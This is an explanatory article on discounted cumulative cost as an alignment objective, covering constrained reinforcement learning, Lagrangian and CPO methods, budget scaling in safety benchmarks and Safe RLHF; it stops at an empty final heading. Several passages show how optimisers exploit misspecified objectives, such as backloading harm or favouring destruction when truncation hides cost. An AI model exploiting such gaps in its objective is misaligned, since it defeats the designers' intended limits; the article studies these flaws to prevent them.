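# Discounted Cumulative Cost as an Objective for Aligning AI Policies

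## Policies, trajectories and discounted cost

Discounted cumulative cost is a score for the behaviour of a system that acts repeatedly. Each step has a cost, the weight on costs shrinks by a fixed ratio from one step to the next, and the score is the expected weighted total. Economists, roboticists and operations researchers use such totals, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. When the costs stand for harm, the total can serve as an alignment objective, a formal statement of what the designer wants an AI system to avoid. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957 and to David Blackwell, who used it in 1962 to avoid totals that grow without limit.

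### A pump and its policies

Suppose a controller checks the condition of a factory's solvent pump once a week and then acts. The pump's condition is the *state*. In the state "due", the controller has two *actions*: service the pump or keep it running. Servicing flushes one litre of solvent into the drain. The next week the pump is "clean" and spills nothing, and the week after it is due again. Keeping it running spills nothing this week, but the next week the pump is "leaking" and loses two litres before a mechanic replaces the seal. The week after, it is due again.

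A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always service" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". A running policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. A coin-tossing controller can produce many different trajectories, which is why the score has to be an average. Write c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s (here, litres spilled) and γ for the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. The *cost functional*, which assigns one number to each policy π, is then

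J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces. The cost at step 0 counts in full, the cost at step 1 counts γ times, the cost at step 2 counts γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.9 and a pump that starts out due, "always service" scores 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ²), or 5.26. "Always run on" scores 2γ/(1 − γ²), or 9.47, and the coin-tosser lands halfway between them at 7.37.

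*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula for cost in a safe-learning problem, where the system pursues a separate reward while keeping the total cost within a budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives costs a separate discount factor, so future harm and future benefit can be discounted at different rates. The same terms apply to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next stretch of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines expected return with the same discounted sum.

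The pump example is adapted from Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, in which one loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 a step later. The better loop changes at γ = 0.5. For the pump, the comparison is between 1 litre and 2γ litres of spilled solvent, so when γ is below 0.5 the controller does better by continuing to run, even though it then spills twice as much. Because changing γ can change the better choice when the factory stays the same, γ is as much a part of the problem statement as the cost of a spill.

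### Changing the sign

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly maximise reward, while control engineers mostly minimise cost. The two are equivalent if the reward at each step is −c, because the discounted sum of rewards is then −J(π), and whichever policy minimises J also maximises −J. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) proves this equivalence for every functional that is linear in the sequence of step costs, including undiscounted totals, discounted totals, long-run averages and their expected values. The equivalence can fail for nonlinear functionals. For example, minimising the largest single cost on a trajectory is different from negating the costs and maximising the largest single reward, because the largest reward depends only on the best step.

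Unlike flipping the sign, adding a constant to every reward can change which policies are best. Knox points out that the best policies stay the same if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but that tasks ending at a goal or a failure generally don't meet this condition. Adding one unit of cost to every step makes an early ending look better than it did before, regardless of why the task ended.

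Rewards and costs also differ in how designers tend to choose them. Georgiev and colleagues complain that using rewards encourages designers to invent incentives until the robot does what they had in mind. They argue instead for "truecost", meaning costs that map directly onto physical quantities such as time or energy. This advice concerns where the numbers should come from, so a designer could follow it with either costs or rewards.

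### The Bellman equation

Adding up infinite sequences for every possible policy would be hopeless. The Bellman equation avoids it by relating the best total from one state to the best totals from the states that can follow. Write V*(s) for the lowest expected discounted cost obtainable from state s. Then

V*(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] ],

where s′ is the next state. In words: pay for this step, add the discounted cost of behaving as well as possible afterwards, and choose the action that makes the sum smallest. For the pump at γ = 0.9 the solution is 5.26 when it is due, 4.74 when clean and 6.74 when leaking. Servicing a due pump costs 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26, whereas running on costs 0.9 × 6.74 = 6.06.

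A computer can find these values by value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose every value starts at zero. On the first sweep, running on appears to cost nothing and servicing appears to cost 1, so running on is the better choice. That sweep also gives the leaking state a value of 2, so on the second sweep running on costs 1.8 and servicing becomes the better choice. It remains so on later sweeps, which only refine the values.

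The discount factor γ keeps the total cost finite and makes the sweeps converge. If no step costs more than c_max, the discounted total cannot exceed c_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 1, both pump policies have infinite totals, so the sum cannot be used to compare them. To see why the sweeps converge, suppose one sweep is applied to each of two different sets of guesses. Averaging over next states and picking the minimum cannot widen the largest gap between the two sets, and the guesses are multiplied by γ, so the gap shrinks to at most γ times its former size. Such an operation is called a contraction. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that the sweeps therefore approach a single solution from any starting point, and that this guarantee does not hold without discounting. The gap shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1. For the pump, the bound guarantees values correct to within 0.01 litres after 62 sweeps at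 γ = 0.9, and after about 850 at γ = 0.99.

Georgiev and colleagues call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" for keeping the sum of costs finite. They note that if a task has a goal, the designer can stop counting costs once the system reaches it, which keeps the sum finite without discounting. A pump that is meant to run indefinitely has no such stopping point, but its designer could still compare policies by average cost per week.

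### How far ahead the sum reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps contribute significantly to the sum.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at step 10 | Weight at step 100 | Weight at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

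The effective horizon is only a rough cut-off. A cost that falls at the horizon still has more than a third of its full weight, and the steps beyond it hold more than a third of the total weight. Dewanto and Gallagher show that ignoring everything from step τ onwards changes the total discounted cost by at most γ^τ c_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, with costs of at most 1, a planner must look 917 steps ahead to guarantee a total within 0.01 of the true value.

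Interpreting the table also requires converting steps into time. Knox does this for automated driving, where a step often lasts a tenth of a second. At that step length, a cost drops to a tenth of its weight after 2.19 seconds at γ = 0.9, 22.9 seconds at γ = 0.99 and nearly four minutes at γ = 0.999. Even at γ = 0.99, a collision one minute away has about 0.24 per cent of the weight of a collision now.

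### Three readings of γ

Why should a later cost count for less at all? The literature has at least three answers, and they lead to the same formula.

One reason to discount future costs is that the process might end. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, start from an undiscounted total and suppose that the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever the controller does. A cost due at step k is then incurred only if the process is still running, which has probability γ^k, so the expected undiscounted total is exactly J(π). Under this reading, γ is a property of the process that an engineer can estimate. Their example is a plant with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. With γ = 0.99, the same formula would describe a plant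 that lasts about four days on average.

The derivation needs a hazard that is constant, known and outside the controller's influence. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may be inaccurate when the ending depends on states or actions, as it surely does for most failures that worry safety engineers. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers the case where the rate of ending is constant but uncertain. If the possible rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the weight on step t falls as 1/(1 + t/β)^α instead of exponentially. With α = 1 and β = 100, the average rate is one in a hundred per step and step 1,000 has a weight of 0.09, compared with about 0.00005 if the rate were known to be exactly one in a hundred.

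Economists usually interpret γ differently, as a person's preference for having good things sooner and bad things later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the formal version to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived exponential discounting from the assumptions that people are impatient and that their preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. γ also corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, one litre spilled today weighs as much as 39 litres spilled a year from now. Whether anyone should accept that rate when the spills harm other people is a moral question that engineering data can't settle.

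Finally, γ may be included because it makes the computation easier. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting "artificial" when the environment itself has none, which makes γ part of the solution method. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that lowering γ tends to stabilise neural network training even when the objective includes no discounting. Knox therefore tells designers to distinguish the discount factor in the problem statement, which determines which policies are best, from the one in the algorithm, which is a training setting.

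The meaning of the pump's 5.26 litres depends on how γ is interpreted. If the pump has a one-in-ten chance of being scrapped each week, 5.26 is a forecast of the litres that "always service" will spill before then. If the pump runs forever and γ represents the designer's preference, total spillage has no limit, and 5.26 is the immediate spill that the designer would regard as equally bad. If γ is only a computational convenience, 5.26 has no meaning of its own, and the calculation is useful only if it ranks the policies in the same order as the undiscounted criterion the designer cares about. Failure records could show that the forecast is wrong, and interviews with the designer could show that the equivalent immediate spill is wrong. Testing the computational use requires comparing its ranking with the undiscounted one.

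### The functional as an alignment objective

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) calls a reward function human-aligned if it faithfully reflects the intended preferences over trajectories. The same standard can apply to costs, but a cost function ranks trajectories only in combination with γ. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They score each pair of reward function and discount factor by how well its ranking agrees with a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for a perfect match. Using the functional as an alignment objective assumes that c, γ and the point where the trajectory stops together reproduce the designer's ranking of possible trajectories.

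The cost function c can be wrong even when the value it gives each outcome seems reasonable. Muslimani and colleagues describe a car that gets a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The order looks right, but a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 4, which beats staying parked. Anyone who would rather leave the car parked than accept those odds has to set the return for a crash below −90. Some published reward functions contain cruder errors. Knox reports a check of nine for automated driving, of which seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never moves, typically because credit for progress had accumulated before the crash.

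Better tools help somewhat. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to tune the eight weights of a simulated lunar landing task to match an expert's preferences. Some were shown a score for how well their weights agreed with those preferences. Their reward functions produced trained landers that reached the pad in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the others. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of that gap is unreliable. It may be more telling that the practitioners changed their weights more than 40 times on average, even on a toy problem.

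The ordinary functional also makes a substantive assumption by using the same discount γ for every transition. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lets the discount depend on the transition, so a designer could give full weight to what follows a chemical spill and less to what follows a missed delivery.

Where the trajectory stops is the easiest of these choices to overlook, because it often looks like bookkeeping. Suppose the factory trains its controller on one-week records. Servicing then costs one litre and running on costs nothing, since the leak comes a week after the record ends. Knox gives the standard remedy, which is to add the discounted value of the last state reached when a run is merely cut off, and to add zero only when the process has truly ended. With this correction, servicing the pump again costs less than running on, at 5.26 litres against 6.06. True endings can also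 distort the comparison, because zero is the lowest possible total when no cost is negative. If wrecking the pump ends the trajectory, no later litres are counted. Unless the designer has assigned the wreck itself a cost above 5.26 litres, destroying a pump that is due for service then has a lower total cost than servicing it.

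## Penalties and cost budgets

So far, the pump controller has only had to minimise spills, but most systems also have a task to accomplish. Suppose that running the pump through a due week lets the factory finish one extra batch of product, for a reward of 1, and that servicing the pump means losing that batch. At γ = 0.9, "always run on" earns a discounted reward of 5.26 and spills a discounted 9.47 litres, while "always service" earns nothing and spills a discounted 5.26 litres. Which policy is better depends on how the designer includes the harm in the objective.

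The designer can penalise cost by picking a weight λ and having the system maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π), where J_r is the discounted reward and J_c the discounted cost. Alternatively, the designer can set a *cost budget* d, and the system maximises J_r(π) among the policies with J_c(π) ≤ d. A decision problem with such limits is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it with any number of costs, each with its own limit, so spills and injuries can be measured in different units.

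Setting a penalty requires deciding how many batches a litre is worth, while setting a budget requires only a tolerable number of litres, which is how permits and safety rules are usually written. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping reward and cost separate stops a system from gaining high reward through harmful behaviour, but this is true only at the budget's limit. Below the limit, an extra litre doesn't lower the optimiser's score, so it will use the whole budget whenever doing so increases reward. A penalty lowers the score for every litre.

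### The constrained problem as a linear program

Both totals depend on the policy in a complicated way, because the probability of being in a state at step 50 depends on the action probabilities at all the earlier steps. The *discounted occupancy measure* gets around this. It is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

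The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The total cost is then a weighted sum of the shares, J_c = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the total reward has the same form. Only some sets of shares are possible, namely the non-negative ones that satisfy, for every state s′,

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, the time spent in a state equals the time due to starting there plus the discounted inflow from other states. The objective, the budget and these balance conditions are all linear in ρ, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves. Dividing each ρ(s, a) by the total share of state s turns the solution back into a policy.

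For the pump, let x be the share of time spent due and running on, and y the share spent due and being serviced. The balance conditions give x + y = 0.526, and the pump spends 0.9x of the time leaking and 0.9y clean. With a budget of 7.37 litres, the program maximizes x subject to 1.8x + y ≤ 0.737. This gives x = 0.263, half of 0.526, so the best policy chooses between running on and servicing with equal probability each time the pump is due.

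Without a budget, the controller doesn't need to randomise. The possible shares form a region with flat sides whose corners are deterministic policies, which never randomise, and a linear objective always has a best point at a corner. A budget cuts through the region and creates new corners partway along the old edges, each a mixture of two deterministic policies. With a single budget, some best policy randomises in at most one state. If the factory forbids randomising and the controller sees only the pump's current state, the controller has to service every time, which leaves 2.1 litres of the budget unused and gives up every extra batch. Finding the best deterministic policy within a budget is also much harder in general. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that this problem is NP-hard,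 which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

### A correct penalty with unsafe solutions

No penalty λ can replace the budget, because none makes the coin-toss that the budget calls for the only best policy. In a due week, running on is worth 1 − 1.8λ and servicing is worth −λ. The best policy therefore always runs on when λ is below 1.25 and always services when λ is above 1.25. At exactly 1.25, the two choices are worth the same, so the coin-toss is no better than any other mixture of them, and half of those mixtures exceed the budget.

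*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two actions. A safe action keeps the system where it is and earns nothing, while a risky action earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure. Let θ be the probability of the risky action, chosen once. With γ = 0.1, the discounted reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The designer tolerates a risk of 0.01, so the best permissible θ is 0.1. Suppose a penalty p for failure replaces this limit. The penalty falls one step after the reward, so the objective becomes γθ(1 − γp). At p = 10 the objective is zero for every θ from 0 to 1. An optimiser can then return θ = 1 as a correct solution to the penalised problem, even though it carries ten times the permitted risk. The only solution is θ = 1 when p is slightly below 10 and θ = 0 when p is slightly above it.

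The example doesn't contradict strong duality, the theorem that usually justifies penalties. Strong duality guarantees that, for some penalty, the constrained optimum is among the best penalised policies, but it doesn't guarantee that the other policies tied with it respect the limit. Massiani and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears if the tolerated risk is zero and the time to failure has an upper bound. Every penalty above some finite threshold then gives policies that are both safe and optimal, although the threshold can be very large when failure takes a long time.

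### Lagrangian updates

The usual way to find the price is to adjust it during training. Liang, Que and Modiano (2018), in *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and look for the policy that maximises it at the λ ≥ 0 that makes this maximum smallest. Training alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, the algorithm improves the policy as if r − λc were the reward. It then measures the cost of the new policy and updates the *Lagrange multiplier*:

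λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_c(π) − d))

where β is a step size. If the measured cost exceeds the budget, harm becomes more expensive, and if there is budget left over, harm becomes cheaper. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses a version of the same scheme.

If we apply this method to the pump, starting from λ = 0 with β = 0.1 and a policy step that finds the exact optimum, the controller at first runs on. Each round it exceeds the budget by 2.11 litres, so λ rises by 0.21. After six rounds λ reaches 1.26, just above the break-even value, and the controller switches to servicing every time. It is now 2.11 litres under budget, so λ falls back to 1.05, the controller runs on again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 7.37 litres, but no single policy has that cost, and every second one is over budget.

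Real training changes the policy in small steps, which makes the swings smaller but does not remove them. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the same lag in neural-network training. The policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small, and is too cautious by the time the multiplier has grown large. Choosing a better step size only partly solves the problem. Liang and colleagues tested a simulated point that collects apples for a reward of 10 and must avoid bombs, with a long-term limit of 0.2 bombs. The plain multiplier update failed to enforce the limit during the first 150 rounds of training. A larger step could speed up the update, but it then over-corrected and became too conservative. They instead estimated a good multiplier from stored data and jumped to it once, after five rounds.

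Belouadah and colleagues keep the gradual update and add a correction that acts only while the cost is over the limit. The correction is strong where changes to the policy barely affect the cost and weak where they affect it a lot. On nine simulated robot tasks, their final policies all had average costs within the limit. The correction speeds up recovery but doesn't prevent violations during training, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

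### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. Each round starts by running the current policy π_k and recording its trajectories. From these the algorithm estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is the expected total after taking that action minus the expected total under the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. There is one advantage for reward, A_r, and another for cost, A_c. An exact identity links advantages to the change in total cost when a new policy π′ replaces the old one:

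J_c(π′) − J_c(π_k) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The average here runs over the states that π′ would visit and the actions it would take. Nobody has run π′ yet, so Achiam and colleagues substitute the states that π_k visited, which is a good approximation if the two policies are similar. The next policy maximises the average reward advantage under two conditions. The predicted cost, J_c(π_k) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ), must not exceed d, and the action probabilities may move by at most δ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. The policies that meet the second condition form the *trust region*. Liang and colleagues point out that the algorithm avoids the slow increase of the multiplier in the ordinary Lagrangian update because it solves for its multiplier from scratch in every round.

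The approximation comes with a bound on how far the new policy can overshoot:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring sign. With δ = 0.01, a typical setting, the multiplier on ε is 12.7 at γ = 0.9 and 1,400 at γ = 0.99. An ε of only 0.01 would then allow an overshoot of 14 units at the longer horizon. This is a worst case that training need not come near, but it shows how little the guarantee promises when γ is close to 1. The proof also assumes exact averages, while the algorithm works from samples. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO finished the four navigation tasks with average costs of 33.3, 27.4, 25.0 and 26.9 against a limit of 25.

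### Haviv's example

In an ordinary decision problem, a plan that is best from the start is also best from every state it later reaches, which is why the Bellman equation can work one state at a time. The operations researcher Moshe Haviv published an example in 1996 in which this fails under a budget. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the budget as a limit of 0.125 on the expected long-run share of time spent in bad states.

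The system enters one of two branches with equal probability. In one, it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states, earns nothing and has no choices to make. In the other, it reaches a state y with two actions. Action a earns $10 per step with very little time in bad states, and action b earns $20 per step with 10 per cent of the time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5 per cent. Calculated from the start, choosing b gives 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15 per cent, so b is forbidden. Calculated from y, it gives 10 per cent, so b is allowed. A controller that follows the original plan therefore takes a, while one that recalculates on reaching y takes b, so the plan lacks *time consistency*. Haviv's limit applies to a long-run average, but a discounted budget has the same defect because it also averages over branches that may never happen.

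Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. The unlucky branch accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the permitted 0.125. The remaining 0.025 belongs to a branch of probability one half, so the limit at y is 0.05, and a is the best action that meets it. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, make this systematic by including the remaining budget b in the state. For discounted expected cost, the resulting equation is

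V(s, b) = max over a and b′ of [ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′, b′(s′))] ], subject to c(s, a) + γ E[b′(s′)] ≤ b

At each step, the controller chooses an action and sets an allowance b′ for each possible next state, which can be no lower than the smallest cost attainable from that state. It then carries forward the allowance for the state it reaches instead of starting again with d. This makes the problem larger because it adds a continuous quantity to every state.

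For the pump, tracking the allowance this way can replace the coin flip. If the controller starts with 7.37 litres, its allowance at the next due week is 7.86 litres if it services the pump and 6.87 if it keeps the pump running without service. It can skip service whenever the allowance covers doing so. The allowance can rise because any unspent part grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. At γ = 0.99, it doubles after 69 steps without harm.

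The repaired plan may not be sensible, since at y the controller turns down $10 a step because of harm in a branch that it now knows it will never enter. A limit on an expected cost can also be too lax. Chong and colleagues describe someone who wants the expected share of time spent broke to stay below 0.3 and who has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below one in eleven, the best plan is to squander any winnings, because such an unlikely branch hardly affects the average. Requiring every trajectory to meet the limit rules out the squandering, but in Haviv's example it leaves no acceptable policy, since half the trajectories break the limit whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only the consequences of decisions. If the original limit of 0.125 applies only to the two outcomes that depend on the choice at y, it permits b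 both from the start and on arrival at y.

Wendl and colleagues track accumulated cost to keep a robot safe while it learns. Their method starts with a cautious policy known to stay within the budget. Before each action, it adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the budget d, the cautious policy takes over immediately. On a real remote-controlled race car, the learned policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one and stayed within the budget throughout training. The guarantee requires an initial cautious policy and a model with reliable error estimates.

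### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

Chang formulates the constrained problem with discount factors γ for reward and β for cost. If the two differ, the linear program above no longer works, because reward is linear in the shares computed with γ and cost is linear in the shares computed with β. The Lagrangian's term at step t is γ^t r − λβ^t c, so the weight on cost relative to reward is λ(β/γ)^t. Because this weight changes with t, the best policy can also change over time.

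With γ = 0.9, β = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, running on is better as long as (γ/β)^t exceeds λ(2β − 1), which is 0.49, so the best plan is to run on in weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6 and service the pump from week 8 onwards. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.9 and λ = 2, the best plan is to service the pump in weeks 0, 2 and 4 and then run on forever. Discounting harm faster than benefit therefore delays the harm instead of preventing it. Under the first set of values, a controller that resets its clock and replans every due week will repeat the week 0 decision to run on, and so will never service the pump.

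Chang avoids these complications with a stricter requirement, that the new policy cost no more from any state than a reference policy supplied by the designer. In each state, the method permits only actions whose immediate cost, plus β times the reference policy's expected later cost, is no higher than the reference policy's cost from that state. Any policy built from permitted actions meets the limit everywhere, whatever the two discount factors are, so choosing among them is an ordinary unconstrained problem. The restriction can exclude better policies that also meet the limit, so the result may not be the best available.

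### Reading a budget

A limit of "25" means nothing until someone says how the costs are added up. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit must be on the same scale as the measured cost, and that many tasks set it as an undiscounted sum over an episode. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion for costs that occur at a steady rate. If an episode has N steps and the permitted cost per step is q, the equivalent discounted budget is

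d = q (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

For a limit of 25 units in 1,000 steps, the rate q is 0.025 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted budget is 2.5. Applying the limit of 25 to the discounted sum instead allows 0.25 per step, or 250 units per episode, ten times the intended limit. Papers also define d differently. *TRC* (2023) writes CPO's limit as d/(1 − γ), so its d is a rate per step, while Achiam and colleagues use d for the discounted total.

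The conversion also depends on the assumption that costs arrive evenly. The same 25 units give very different discounted sums if they come in a burst:

| When the 25 units occur | Discounted sum at γ = 0.99 | Discounted sum at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One per step in the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 24.7 |
| Evenly over 1,000 steps | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| One per step in the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 9.3 |

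A policy can therefore exploit even a correctly converted budget. At γ = 0.99, a policy that causes no harm for 368 steps and one unit of harm at each of the remaining 632 stays within the discounted budget of 2.5.

The standard benchmarks mix discounted and undiscounted cost. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, contain simulated robots that earn reward for reaching goals or moving forward and incur costs for entering hazards or exceeding a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the successor, defines cost as an infinite discounted sum. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluates tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. The networks that predict future cost train on discounted targets, but the scores use undiscounted totals. Belouadah and colleagues likewise define the constraint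 with discounting but compare average episode cost with 25, and Wendl and colleagues prove their guarantee for discounted cost but report undiscounted cost.

This mixture does not necessarily make the trained policies ten times too harmful. Tetteh and Fleming note that the multiplier update may use the costs of recent complete episodes, so that the multiplier responds to the undiscounted total even though the cost predictions are discounted. The multiplier can then be right for the episode as a whole while the policy gets little information about which early action caused a late cost. Still, a guarantee proved for a discounted budget is little help in interpreting a score of 25 on the benchmark. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its budget without discounting but still discounts reward.

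### Rare and large harms

A correctly scaled budget still limits only an average. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that causes no harm in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 units of harm in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, below the budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The Lagrangian update is the same for this policy as for one with a cost of 10 in every episode, because both have the same value of J_c − d. A limit on the total also doesn't ensure that each action is acceptable. *From Cumulative Constraints* therefore uses the remaining budget and time to set a maximum cost for the next action, and checks each proposed action against it.

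To see how common the problem is, Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. That average ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. CPO came closest to looking safe, with a mean cost of 19 on one task, but its ten worst episodes there averaged 139. It had also largely stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 when three other algorithms reached about 25. Each figure comes from only one to four training runs, and some of the means are much worse than other groups report. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that uses the multiplier update, had a mean cost of 55 here, while Belouadah and colleagues report 22 on a similarly named task. The exact multiples are therefore less reliable than the gap between the average and the worst episodes.

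Making the constraint stricter did not close that gap. On a hazard-dense navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried penalties based on the worst episodes, predictions of whether the robot could still avoid harm from a given state, and a version that included the remaining budget in the state. As the constraint tightened, reward fell towards zero while cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above roughly 130 units. On two locomotion tasks with a speed limit, using the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget without losing reward, including the ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower internal limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tasks explain the difference. A robot can run well below the speed limit and still cover ground, so episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common, but in the navigation task the hazards may lie where the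 robot needs to pass.

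## Cost objectives for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a cost budget to a language model, assigning costs to harmful text instead of spills and collisions. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce responses that the network scores highly. When people give a single preference, they have to weigh helpfulness and safety together. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so two careful raters can disagree about which is better overall.

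Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters first marked each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once on each criterion. Raters agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. The improvement is modest, and the remaining disagreement limits how accurate any cost learned from these labels can be.

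### The reward model and the cost model

The reward model R is a network trained on the helpfulness rankings to give each response a score. It predicts that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training maximizes the predicted probability of the recorded choices. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score, such as 4, has no meaning by itself.

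The *cost model* C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but a budget needs an absolute scale, so C is also trained to make σ(C) match the safe-or-unsafe label. A cost of 0 therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe, while a cost of 3 corresponds to a 95 per cent chance of the unsafe label and a cost of −3 to a 5 per cent chance. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. On test data, these models predicted the safety label correctly 85 to 96 per cent of the time and ranked pairs correctly about three-quarters of the time.

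### Training under the constraint

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. With x for the prompt, y for the response and d for the budget, the problem is

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] ≤ d

The budget d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A negative budget is possible because these costs can be negative, which also lets harmless text offset harmful text. For example, nine responses at −5 and one at +10 average −3.5, which satisfies a budget of −3 even though the tenth response is almost certainly harmful.

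The training alternates between policy and multiplier, as in the pump example, but updates the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (E[C] − d)

where α is a step size. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost 2 above the budget raises λ by about 8 per cent. The policy update divides the combined objective R − λC by 1 + λ, so a large λ shifts the balance between the two scores without inflating the updates. Another penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the text it produced before training.

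Researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. From the second round onwards, they also wrote new prompts designed to draw harmful answers from the latest version. Human raters judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the final model, Beaver-v3. In the human evaluation, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These differences correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons, respectively.

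Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 to find out whether λ needed to change during training. The two smallest and three largest improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. They tested only those two values between 0.5 and 5, so a better-tuned fixed penalty might have come closer.

### Successors to Safe RLHF

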